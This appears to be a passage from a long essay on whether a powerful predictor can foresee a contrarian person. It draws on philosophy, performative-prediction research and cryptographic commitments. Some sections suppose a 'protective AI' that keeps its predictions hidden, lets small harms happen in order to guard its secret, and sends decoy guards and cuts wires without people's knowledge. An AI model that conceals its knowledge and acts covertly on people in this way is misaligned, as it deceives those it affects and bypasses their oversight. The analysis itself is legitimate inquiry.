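The comparison also greatly overstates what the person can compute, because nobody can use their brain as a general-purpose computer. Someone doing one sum a second on paper would take 19 billion years to repeat what the predictor computes in 0.6 milliseconds. They would also need its program and data. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the storage capacity of a brain at roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. If the predictor's description of the person is that long, reading it at 1,500 characters a minute would take more than a million years.

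The figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the figure. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 per cent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his central figure, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶.

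Predicting what one person will do may, however, take a more detailed model than matching what brains can do, since two people can be equally good at chess and choose different moves. The computation required rises steeply with the level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁸ operations a second for a model of neurons that send each other spikes, 10²² for one that includes the electrical behaviour of the cells, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their chemistry. At 10²¹ operations a second, the predictor would simulate the ten minutes in 0.6 seconds at the first level, 100 minutes at the second and 69 days at the third. If the prediction required that much detail, the predictor would miss its deadline. The person would still be unable to work out the prediction, so both players would have to guess.

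Existing computers can already run simple models at the scale of a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion connections on most of a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine. They built the model from brain scans, which do not record the individual connections needed to copy one person. The assumed predictor is about 370 times as fast as LineShine's theoretical peak. CerebroSim sustained only about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the processors it used. This fits the point in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations at the scale of mammal brains more than raw processing power does.

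Smaller models of brain tissue already run faster than the tissue itself. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a machine that simulates a standard model of a small cortical circuit 20 times faster than real time.

Zanichelli and colleagues think a shortage of data is a more fundamental problem than hardware. They also warn against models that imitate a person's behaviour without reproducing its causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style and opinions, but would probably fail in a situation unlike anything in the diary. A person who has just learned about a powerful predictor and wants to defeat it may well be in such a situation.

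### Eight billion people and their computers

The predictor is a million times faster than one unaided person, but there are many people, and they have computers. The table uses the same 10²¹ operations a second for the predictor, and assumed speeds of 10¹⁸ for a large supercomputer and 10¹² for a phone.

| Agent | Operations per second | Predictor's speed relative to the agent | Time to simulate ten minutes |
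|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000 times | 0.6 milliseconds |
| One person with a supercomputer | about 10¹⁸ | 1,000 times | 0.6 seconds |
| Eight billion phones | 8 × 10²¹ | one eighth | 80 minutes |
| Eight billion brains | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1/8,000 | 56 days |

A predictor that has an overwhelming advantage over any one person could not simulate everybody in real time. To be a million times faster than all human brains combined, it would need 8 × 10³⁰ operations a second.

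Even so, humanity could not necessarily work out the prediction by joining forces. People cannot combine their brains into one computer. Their phones together could, on these figures, repeat a second of the predictor's work in an eighth of a second, but people would have to get hold of the program and the data, divide up the calculation, and keep the phones from spending most of their time waiting for one another. A few large data centres would be more practical, and someone with the help of an equally strong AI would have no disadvantage in computing power.

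On most days, most people are not trying to outwit anyone, so a protective AI could use models that need little compute for them and run detailed simulations only for the few who are. It could not simulate those few in isolation, because other people supply many of a person's inputs. The compute needed to predict one person for ten minutes therefore depends on how many others might reach that person in that time.

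### Is the advantage in speed arbitrary?

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), Rummens and Cuypers reject the idea that the dispute has anything to do with speed. They attribute this idea to Lewis and Richardson and to a 1971 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. In the contest they describe, the predictor makes a secret prediction, the agent discovers it and decides to do the opposite, the predictor secretly revises its prediction, and so on until time runs out with the faster player ahead.

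Rummens and Cuypers consider three versions of this race between predictor and agent. If both have finite speeds, the result depends on which is faster, and anyone who wants an unpredictable agent can stipulate that the agent is. If both are infinitely fast, the prediction flips back and forth without ever settling. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it wins, but they call this asymmetry arbitrary. They add that the faster the agent is, the later the predictor has to make its final prediction. Eventually it is just waiting until the agent has no time left to react, which is hardly prediction. They therefore require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed time well before the act.

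These objections work against the claim that some predictor could predict every possible agent. Rummens and Cuypers ask whether anything inside a deterministic universe could predict everything that happens in it, so they can assume an agent as fast as they like. But a person cannot make their brain faster by assuming it is. If someone builds a predictor a million times faster than a brain, that advantage is real, and taking it into account is not arbitrary.

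Such a predictor doesn't have to wait either. In the example of ten minutes' thought, it could print its prediction and seal it in an envelope within the first millisecond, more than 599 seconds before the person acted. For the calculation to take even half of the ten minutes, the person would have to think 500,000 times as fast as the assumed brain.

In Rummens and Cuypers' main example, the predictor fails because the agent learns the prediction at a fixed time. More computing power does not help against an agent who is told the prediction and always does the opposite, so revealed predictions need a separate answer. But if the envelope containing the prediction stays shut, the person has plenty of time to react but does not know what was predicted.

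Rummens and Cuypers reply that the paradox is the same if the agent calculates the prediction itself, as in Scriven's version. That is true if the agent can do the calculation, which means knowing enough about the starting conditions to work out what the predictor will print, and finishing in time. Assuming that a person could do this against a vastly faster machine is at least as arbitrary as assuming that the machine is faster.

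### Reasoning about the predictor without simulating it

The person may not need to repeat the predictor's calculation. Anyone can tell that 48,317 times 2,906 is even without multiplying, because 2,906 is even. The time hierarchy theorem rules out only a general shortcut, so a person might be able to prove something about the predictor's answer in far fewer steps than the predictor took to reach it.

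Vladimir_Nesov describes a limited version of the proof-searching trick from matching pennies. The agent searches for proofs about its own choice for only a fixed number of steps, *N*. No proof the search would reach can predict the choice, and the agent never has to simulate anyone.

But the protection ends after *N* steps. A complete record of the agent's calculation is a proof of what the agent will do, and a predictor that can search through longer proofs can find it. If *N* is a million, the agent is safe from predictors that stop after a million steps of the same search, but not from one that can search for a billion. Nesov notes that acting against another agent's predictions requires enough computing power to anticipate its conclusions. The weaker agent lacks that power.

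The weaker player can sometimes predict the stronger one, though. In "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem, a powerful agent faces a weak predictor. One box contains $1,000. A second box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can simulate the predictor to learn what is in the second box, and then it has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Even a weak predictor can follow this argument, so it predicts that the agent will take both boxes. The second box is therefore empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

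Nesov suggests a way for them to do better. The predictor expects the agent to take one box only if it can prove that the agent will. The agent takes both boxes if it discovers within a few steps that the predictor expects it to take one. The commenter Wei Dai objected that a proof of the predictor's answer always exists, since the agent can simulate the predictor. Nesov replied that the agent would decide before finishing the simulation. Whether this works is one of the open problems at the end of the post.

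In both versions, the weak player has a chance because the strong player's behaviour follows from a short argument. Nesov's agent keeps its reasoning short on purpose, because it benefits when the predictor understands it. A predictor in matching pennies has the opposite incentive. If a simple argument would reveal which side of the coin the predictor will show, the predictor will probably find that argument before the agent does and allow for the agent finding it too.

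A person also cannot work out the prediction just from knowing that the predictor is always right, because they would first have to know what they will do. If *P* is now the prediction and *A* is the act, the predictor's reliability means that *P* = *A*, and a plan to do the opposite means that *A* = not-*P*. Together these give *A* = not-*A*, which no act can satisfy. Rummens and Cuypers use these equations for an imaginary observer outside the universe, whose predictions leave no trace that anyone inside could calculate from. Someone who knows only that a predictor is reliable is no better able to calculate its prediction.

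In practice, the person would keep changing their mind. If they were inclined to show heads, they would reason that the predictor expects heads and that they should show tails, but the predictor will have anticipated that too. They have to stop eventually, and when they stop depends on their patience, their mood and the time they have left. The predictor's calculation already takes all of these into account.

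Guessing the prediction and doing the opposite works against a forecaster that relies on a person's habits. A man who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years can work out, without simulating anyone, that the café staff expect him to order coffee, and he can order tea instead. But a predictor that had modelled his wish to surprise it would have predicted tea, and he can't tell which kind of predictor he is facing.

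## When the prediction is revealed or shows in the predictor's actions

If the café staff tell the man they expect him to order tea, he can order coffee, however much calculation went into their prediction. The standard reply does not help once someone has told the agent the prediction.

### A box with two lights

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". It needs only an inverter, one of the simplest parts in electronics, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0.

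In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) does the same with a computer program a few lines long. The user types in a prediction of whether the program will output "true" or "false", and the program then outputs the other one. Reading the program is enough to understand it completely, but the user still can't type in a correct prediction.

A predictor that performs 10²¹ operations a second has no advantage over a box that performs one if the predictor has to reveal its prediction before the box acts. Ismael points out that even unlimited information, time and computing power wouldn't help the predictor, because the box can still respond to the prediction by doing the opposite.

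Anyone who doesn't have to enter their prediction into the box can easily predict what it will do. If one person enters "green", a second person who is watching knows that the red light will flash.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers describe a predictor that must print either 0 or 1 at a fixed time. The agent sees this output, *P*, and later makes a choice, *A*, which is also either 0 or 1.

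*P* = *A* (the prediction has to be correct)

*A* = not-*P* (the agent does the opposite of what it has read)

so *P* = not-*P*

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies the last line. Learning more about the agent doesn't help, because the predictor already knows exactly how the agent will respond.

This doesn't make the agent's choice uncertain. Suppose the programmers tell the predictor to print 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The agent will then choose 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can work this out in advance. But if the predictor printed 1 instead, the agent would choose 0.

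Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven missed this. He concluded that the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none. They reply that the information can correctly imply that the agent will choose 1, but the predictor can't print that conclusion where the agent will read it.

They contrast this predictor with an imaginary observer outside the universe. Let *U* be the initial state of a deterministic universe, and let *g* and *h* be the rules by which the laws of nature turn that state into a printout and a choice. Let *P\** be the outside observer's prediction.

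| | Predictor inside the universe | Observer outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **What the laws fix** | *P* = *g*(*U*), *A* = *h*(*U*) | *P* = *g*(*U*), *A* = *h*(*U*) |
| **What a correct prediction requires** | *P* = *A* | *P\** = *A* |
| **Unknowns** | two | three |

The outside observer can always set *P\** equal to *A*, because *P\** is not an event in the universe and affects nothing there. The embedded predictor cannot freely set *P* equal to *A*, because the laws have already fixed both, and whether they match depends on the circumstances.

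Every real predictor is embedded in the world it predicts, but its influence on that world is often too small to matter. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but Rummens and Cuypers note that astronomers can safely ignore it. Ismael makes the same point about predicting tides, and adds that predictions are far more disruptive among people, who care what others expect of them. But a prediction about someone that stays in a locked file on another continent will normally have no noticeable effect on what they do. In practice, a predictor that keeps its predictions secret is in nearly the same position as the outside observer.

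### Why a perfect predictor and the box cannot meet

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle, and could calculate the entire future from them. Suppose this intelligence lives in a deterministic universe and has to tell the box what it predicts the box will do. The box always does the opposite of the prediction it receives, so it and an intelligence that is never wrong cannot both exist and work properly. Philosophers disagree about why this is impossible, and about whether the impossibility needs explaining.

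Ismael has proposed two explanations. The earlier one, from a 2016 book, is that the laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens and don't force anything to happen. Philosophers call this view "Humean" after David Hume. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, defends this explanation by comparing the laws to a melody. A listener may recognize a tune after four notes, but which tune it is depends on all its notes, including those still to come. If the listener has to state each guess by playing a note on the same piano, and someone has rigged the piano so that every guess changes the tune into a different one, the listener can't guess correctly. In the same way, the laws summarize everything that happens, including what the box does, so if the predictor derived a false prediction from some laws, those were not the true laws.

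Dorst admits that the explanation works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of relativity. The explanation also matters little for a predictor that is very capable but not perfect, because such a predictor can use a wiring diagram to predict what the box will do, without knowing the ultimate laws of nature.

Ismael's later explanation is that nothing inside the universe can know the universe's complete state. In Newton's physics, a predictor that has collected every fact also needs to know that it has missed none, since one more object could exert a force that changes the outcome. In relativity, no signal travels faster than light, so a predictor standing next to a person cannot yet have received any signal from something happening now 200,000 kilometres away, even though that event could affect what the person does one second from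 now.

This limit applies to secret predictions too. For a capable predictor, it is an extreme case of the ordinary problem that unobserved events can affect a choice. The predictor can make such surprises less likely by watching more of the surroundings, and very few choices depend on events 200,000 kilometres away.

Dorst objects that missing knowledge can't be what defeats the predictor. A predictor could guess that it had all the facts and be right by luck, and the box would still falsify its prediction. The same goes for imprecise measurements. Someone could build a box that responds the same way to any position of a lever within a wide range, so that rough data would be enough to predict it. This second case resembles that of a capable but imperfect predictor, which may have all the data it needs and still fail because it has to reveal its answer.

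According to Dorst and Syrakos, Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the puzzle should be understood using Turing's proof about programs that never stop. Syrakos replies that Turing's result concerns whether a program will *ever* do something, whereas its first trillion steps are predictable and the box flashes at a known time. That is true, but the comparison with Turing's proof doesn't require unlimited time, because the machine in Arora's proof of the time hierarchy theorem reverses an answer within a fixed number of steps. If Gijsbers is right, no predictor can be correct about every device that has access to its answers. This doesn't mean that a person without that access is unpredictable.

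Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin, also writing in 2021, held that a logical impossibility needs no explanation. Dorst finds their case compelling but would still prefer an explanation if there is one. Syrakos offers a very simple one, using a row of dominoes that is about to topple. The player must predict whether the last domino will fall and indicate the prediction by placing a heavy block. The player predicts that it will fall by putting the block right behind it, which props it up, or that it will stay up by putting the block further away, where it supports nothing.

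Without the word "predict", the player's instructions are to prop up the domino so that it falls, or to leave it unsupported so that it stands, which is obviously impossible. Syrakos also explains that a computer simulating the whole room, itself included, moment by moment, would get stuck when the simulation reached the point where the computer's own arm places the block. To continue, it would need the final answer, which it had not yet calculated.

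Syrakos's explanation seems sufficient for anyone who wants to predict people. Even a very capable predictor can't make a prediction come true if revealing it causes the opposite. The box has no special freedom, and the predictor need not be missing any facts. None of the other explanations shows how the predictor could avoid this problem, or implies that it would fail if it kept the prediction secret.

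### A design for a laboratory version

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, August 2026) shows how to build a physics experiment that does the opposite of what a predictor predicts. The electronics that control quantum computers can increasingly read stored data and change their settings during a run. In principle, a controller could therefore run a predictor on a description of the current experiment, then change a setting to produce the opposite of the predicted result. Wani and colleagues prove that for every predictor that always answers by a deadline, there is an experiment of this kind that it gets wrong.

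Their simplest design sends a single particle of light into a device that splits its path in two and then joins the paths again. One of two detectors then clicks, depending on whether the controller shifts the light wave on one path by half a wavelength. If the predictor says the first detector will click, the controller applies the shift and the second one clicks. If the predictor names the second detector, the controller does not shift the wave.

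The light must not arrive before the controller has finished. It travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in a microsecond, so a predictor that took a millisecond would need a fibre 200 kilometres long.

Wani and colleagues proved the theorem but ran no experiment. The optical device and a second version that uses an error-corrected quantum circuit are both proposals, and the paper calculates their resource requirements and error rates. The result depends little on quantum physics, since an ordinary computer could carry out the same reversal. Choosing its answer at random would not help the predictor, because the controller reverses whatever answer comes out.

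The theorem covers only the worst case, so a predictor that fails on the experiment built to defeat it may still be right about nearly all other experiments. The controller is also powerful, because it contains the whole predictor and has time to run it.

Wani and colleagues propose a safeguard called a "Gödel-safe architecture", in which engineers block every route by which an analysis of an experimental run could change that run's result. They may still log the analysis, send it to an auditor or use it to choose the settings for a later run. Current error-correction systems in quantum computers already meet this condition, because they react to measurements and don't examine their own programs. A protective AI could not follow this rule strictly, because it couldn't protect anyone at the time if it only logged its predictions.

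### How predictions leak

A predictor that acts on its predictions may reveal them without announcing them. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who reads a driver's terrible record and refuses to insure the car against collisions. The driver can tell that the agent expects another serious accident, and may prove the agent wrong by driving more carefully.

Sometimes a person learns that a prediction exists but not what it is. Scriven imagines someone smirking at a friend and claiming to know whether the friend will marry a certain girl. The friend can still choose at random.

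Matching pennies shows how much a leak costs. Suppose that the agent sees the prediction in a share *q* of the rounds and does the opposite each time. The predictor loses all of those rounds. Even if it wins all the others:

accuracy = 1 − *q*

average winnings = 2(1 − *q*) − 1 = 1 − 2*q* pennies per round

When half of its predictions leak (*q* = 1/2), the predictor is right half the time and wins nothing on average. If more than half leak, it does better by tossing a coin, provided it tosses too late for the agent to see the result and do the opposite. If the predictor knows which rounds will leak, it can toss a coin only in those and be right in 1 − *q*/2 of all rounds.

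| Share of rounds that leak | Accuracy if it always uses its prediction | Accuracy if it always tosses a late coin | Accuracy if it tosses a late coin only when there is a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Fewer leaks are enough to defeat an imperfect predictor. If its secret predictions are right 80 per cent of the time and a fraction *q* of them leak, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which falls to 50 per cent when 37.5 per cent leak. The predictor can tolerate more leaks when the person has more options, because random guessing would succeed much less often. With a hundred equally good hiding places, police who could always predict the fugitive's choice should keep using their predictions unless more than 99 per cent of them leak.

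The agent doesn't need to read the prediction perfectly either. Suppose the predictor has a nervous habit, like a poker player's tell, that lets the agent read its prediction correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the agent always does the opposite of what it reads, and the predictor can't detect when the agent has misread it, the predictor is right only 40 per cent of the time.

However, a predictor that knows about a leak can use it to bluff. It can let the agent see "heads", expect the agent to show tails, and then show tails itself. Once the agent suspects this, it no longer knows whether to do the opposite of what it sees. A leak therefore helps the agent most when the predictor doesn't know about it or can no longer change its move.

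### Saving a secret for when it matters

A predictor can also reveal its predictions after the event. An agent that keeps losing may realize that the predictor knows something and start choosing at random. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret knowledge about someone to save that knowledge until it can bring a very large gain, because using it sacrifices later success.

Suppose a predictor and an agent play eleven rounds of matching pennies. The stake is one penny in each of the first ten rounds and 100 pennies in the eleventh. The predictor has secret information that lets it win every time, but after each win there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent catches on and tosses a coin from then on.

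If the predictor uses its secret from the start, it can expect to win about 4.5 pennies in the first ten rounds. The chance that the agent still suspects nothing in the eleventh is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so that round is worth about 11 pennies on average, for a total of about 15. If the predictor tosses a coin in the first ten rounds and saves its secret for the last, it can expect to win 100 pennies.

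This advice is uncomfortable for a protector, because it means allowing small harms it could have prevented. Scriven notices a similar problem in theology. If people can act against predictions, God can know what they will do only by keeping that knowledge from them, so omniscience to some degree limits God's power to act benevolently. A protective AI would face the same conflict whenever helping someone would reveal what it knows.

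### Sealed predictions

A predictor can prove its ability without revealing its prediction in advance. It can seal the prediction in an envelope, or commit to it cryptographically, and reveal it after the person has acted. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this reply to the contrarian in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*.

An envelope needs a trustworthy keeper, since a dishonest predictor could prepare one for each outcome and open the right one. A cryptographic commitment does the same job without a keeper. It can use a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code and is infeasible to run backwards:

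1. The predictor writes down "heads" followed by a long random number.
2. It calculates the code for this text and publishes the code.
3. The person shows a coin.
4. The predictor publishes the text, and anyone can check that it gives the same code.

Without the random number, the person could calculate the codes for "heads" and "tails" and see which one the predictor had published.

To cheat, the predictor would need a text beginning with "heads" and another beginning with "tails" that give the same code. With a good 256-bit hash function, finding two texts with the same code takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 11 billion years at 10²¹ attempts a second.

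A superintelligent predictor might find a weakness in the hash function, though. Cryptographers also have commitments that the predictor couldn't change with any amount of computing power. With these, the prediction stays secret only because the other player can't break the code, which is a reasonable assumption for an unaided human.

If a predictor made a hundred sealed predictions about someone's coin and nearly all were right, that would show it could predict that person, but not that it could have used the predictions to stop the person from doing anything, because they stayed sealed until it was too late.

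### Acting without showing the prediction

A protector can sometimes wait to act until the person has no time left to react. If an AI expects a man to press a detonator at noon, it can cut the wire a tenth of a second before. People usually need about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, so he will press the button anyway. This works even if waiting that long no longer counts as predicting.

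The AI could also act earlier, where the man can't see it. If it disconnects the detonator overnight, he will still press the button as predicted, but nothing will explode. This works because the AI changes the outcome without changing anything he knows when he acts. Afterwards he will know that someone expected him to press the button, and he may check the wiring next time.

Protecting people from a contrarian is harder when the protection is visible, because it can reveal the AI's prediction. The refused driver shows that such a leak can be harmless or even useful. If a contrarian sees guards arrive, realizes that the AI predicts violence, and stays peaceful out of spite, the AI was wrong but nobody gets hurt. But if guards come only when the AI predicts violence, their absence reveals that it predicts none, and the contrarian can attack. The AI would do better to predict what the contrarian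 will do if the guards come and what they will do if the guards stay away.

The predictor can also make its actions less informative. Suppose an AI watches 10,000 people and predicts that ten of them will be violent. If it sends guards only to those ten, each of them can tell what it predicted. If it also sends guards to 990 others chosen at random, someone who sees a guard learns only that there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI predicted violence from them. But this takes a hundred times as many guards, and anyone who sees no guard still knows that the AI didn't predict violence from them, because all ten suspects got one. To remove that clue, the AI would have to guard all 10,000 people or use hidden guards for some of the ten.

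## Predictions that stay true after people learn of them

A public forecaster can work out beforehand how people will respond and announce a forecast that their response makes true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the doubt about whether such forecasts exist to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who hear them may act in ways that make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that a public forecast can change what people do and still be correct, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper.

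### Allowing for the response

Suppose that 90 per cent of the drivers leaving a city would take the motorway if they heard no forecast. The radio then announces what share will take it, and each percentage point in the announcement sends half a percentage point of the drivers to the back roads. If *p* is the announced share and *f*(*p*) is the share who then take the motorway:

*f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

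Announcing 0.9 empties half the motorway, since *f*(0.9) = 0.45. Announcing 0.45 doesn't work either, because *f*(0.45) = 0.675. The forecaster needs a fixed point, which is a forecast that equals the response it causes:

*p* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

1.5*p* = 0.9

*p* = 0.6

If the radio announces that 60 per cent of drivers will take the motorway, 60 per cent do. Scriven points out that even drivers who know how the forecaster arrived at the figure have no reason to ignore it, because the forecaster has already allowed for the chance that they will.

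A forecast like this exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the response jump. A share can't be less than 0 or more than 1, so *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or above at *p* = 0, and zero or below at *p* = 1. Because *f* has no jumps, this difference must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about market prices, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that also covers forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

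The proof doesn't specify *f*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster even has to know how far people will believe the announcement. If only half of the drivers believe the radio, the response becomes 0.9 − 0.25*p*, and the correct announcement is 72 per cent. If the forecaster still announced 60 per cent, 75 per cent of drivers would take the motorway. In more realistic models of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that this can happen even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

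Scriven objects that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing two things the voters don't: how they would have voted without a forecast, and how they respond to one. A contrarian rich enough to repeat the poll could find these out and spoil an exact forecast. But one contrarian driver among a million can change the share of drivers who take the motorway by only a millionth.

*f* is never perfectly continuous, because a group contains a whole number of people. If each of 1,000 drivers leaves the motorway at a different announced figure, *f* falls in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and the best forecast is off by at most that much. The steps get larger as the group gets smaller, and with a single driver *f* falls from 1 to 0 in one step.

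### A jump at 50 per cent

A large group's behavior can also change abruptly if many people respond to the same figure. Scriven's counterexample to Simon is an election between two candidates in which some voters desert whoever the pollsters expect to win. These voters need not be contrarians, since they might want a candidate to get a respectable vote but not to take office.

Suppose that 55 per cent of voters support candidate A, and that 10 per cent of all voters will switch from A to B if the forecast puts A above 50 per cent.

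| Announced share for A | Actual share for A |
|---|---|
| 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 51% | 45% |
| 55% | 45% |

Announcing any figure up to 50 per cent produces a result of 55, and announcing any higher figure produces 45, so no announcement is correct. If only 3 per cent of voters were ready to switch, the pollster could correctly announce 52 per cent. The forecast therefore fails only when enough voters would switch to change the winner. Scriven thinks such a jump in the result at 50 per cent is quite plausible in real elections, because that is where the predicted winner changes.

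Jumps also occur when officials act on a forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

### One contrarian and the forecast of one half

Now suppose there is only one person, who is playing matching pennies and hears a forecast *p* of the chance that they will show heads. A contrarian shows heads if *p* is below one half and tails if it is above. Only a forecast of exactly one half could be correct, and only if the contrarian responds by tossing a fair coin. This would be a natural response, since the forecast doesn't favour either side. But if the contrarian always shows heads on hearing "one half", the predictor has no correct forecast to give.

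The forecast is useless even when it is correct, because someone who had never heard of this person could have made it, and a predictor that relies on it wins half the rounds.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, turn this into a theorem about computer programs. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. Their oracle answers questions of the form "Does program *M* output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?", where *M* may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

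Let *M* be a contrarian program that asks whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. There are three cases:

- If *q* is more than one half, *M* outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle should then always answer no, so *q* should be 0.
- If *q* is less than one half, *M* outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle should then always answer yes, so *q* should be 1.
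- If *q* is exactly one half, so is the probability that *M* outputs 1, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Only the third case is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer such questions about every program that consults it, as long as the program always ends with a 0 or a 1. Two players who choose their moves using this oracle reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, both players then show heads half the time.

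The oracle escapes the diagonal argument, but it cannot predict what the contrarian will do next. It can only give the odds, which for a contrarian are the same as a coin's. It gives them exactly, since it will always answer yes if someone asks whether *M* outputs 1 more than 30 per cent of the time, and no if they ask about 70 per cent.

### Calibration without foresight

A forecaster who plays many rounds against a contrarian can avoid the defeat in Oakes's proof by randomizing. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes, and proves that a forecaster who randomizes can stay calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) states the usual condition that the adversary may see everything the forecaster does except the random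 draw.

One way to do this is to keep a running score for each figure the forecaster uses. Suppose rounds with a forecast of 40 per cent have so far produced six more heads than forecast, and rounds with a forecast of 41 per cent have produced three fewer. The forecaster now picks one of the two figures at random, and is twice as likely to pick 41 because its error is half as large.

If the agent shows heads, a draw of 40 increases the error at 40, but a draw of 41 reduces the error at 41. If the agent shows tails, the effects are reversed. The forecaster sets the odds of the draw so that these effects almost cancel out on average, whatever the agent does, and the errors stay small compared with the number of rounds. An agent that saw the draw first could make both errors grow by showing heads after every 40 and tails after every 41.

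Perdomo shows that randomizing still helps, in a weaker sense, when people hear the figure before they act. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. But if a forecaster announces 50 per cent half the time and 50.001 per cent the other half, the event happens 51 per cent of the time after the first figure and 49.001 per cent of the time after the second. The average forecast and the average outcome are then both 50.0005 per cent.

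The same trick works on a contrarian who always shows heads after hearing that the chance of heads is 50%, and tails after hearing that it is 50.001%. Heads comes up half the time, about as often as forecast. Checking the two forecasts separately would show that the contrarian defeated every forecast, but a test that treats almost identical forecasts alike will not detect this.

Calibration is therefore a poor measure of foresight, and the Brier score is a better one. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Foster and Hart (2023) compare two calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The one who forecasts a 100 per cent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 per cent on dry days gets a perfect score of 0, while the one who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

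Perdomo's forecaster also scores about 0.25, but it could get a much better score, 0.01, by announcing 100 per cent every time. Although that forecast slightly overstates the odds, the event would happen 99 per cent of the time because the announcement itself brings it about.

### Forecasts that settle through retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies that use machine learning often deal with such effects by trial and error. They train a model on recent data, use its predictions, collect new data and train it again.

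A model is "performatively stable" if training a new model on the data that it produces gives the same model again. This is the fixed point of 1954 with a whole model in place of a single number. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining always reaches one:

*ρ* = *εβ*/*γ* < 1

Here *ε* (the sensitivity) is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. *β* and *γ* describe the measure of error that training minimizes. *β* is the most its slope can change when the model or the data changes by one unit, and *γ* is the least it curves as the model changes.

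In the motorway example, with squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal and *ρ* is the 0.5 in the formula. If the radio first announces 90 per cent and then always announces the last share it observed, its next announcements are 45, 67.5, 56.25, 61.9 and so on. Each is half as far from 60 as the one before.

If the drivers responded three times as strongly, with *f*(*p*) = 1.5 − 1.5*p* (but never below 0 or above 1), 60 per cent would still be the correct announcement. But a radio station that started at 70 would next announce 45, 82.5 and 26.25, then alternate between 100 and 0 for ever. With a contrarian whose response jumps at one half, retraining makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 from the start.

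With only one number to announce, the station could still find 60 per cent by repeatedly trying the figure halfway between one that proved too low and one that proved too high. There is no such easy method when the forecast consists of many numbers that affect one another. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once *ρ* is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is "PPAD-complete", which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method for that problem. If a forecast covers enough people who respond strongly to each other's forecasts, a predictor with far more computing power than any person could therefore know that a self-consistent forecast exists but be unable to find it.

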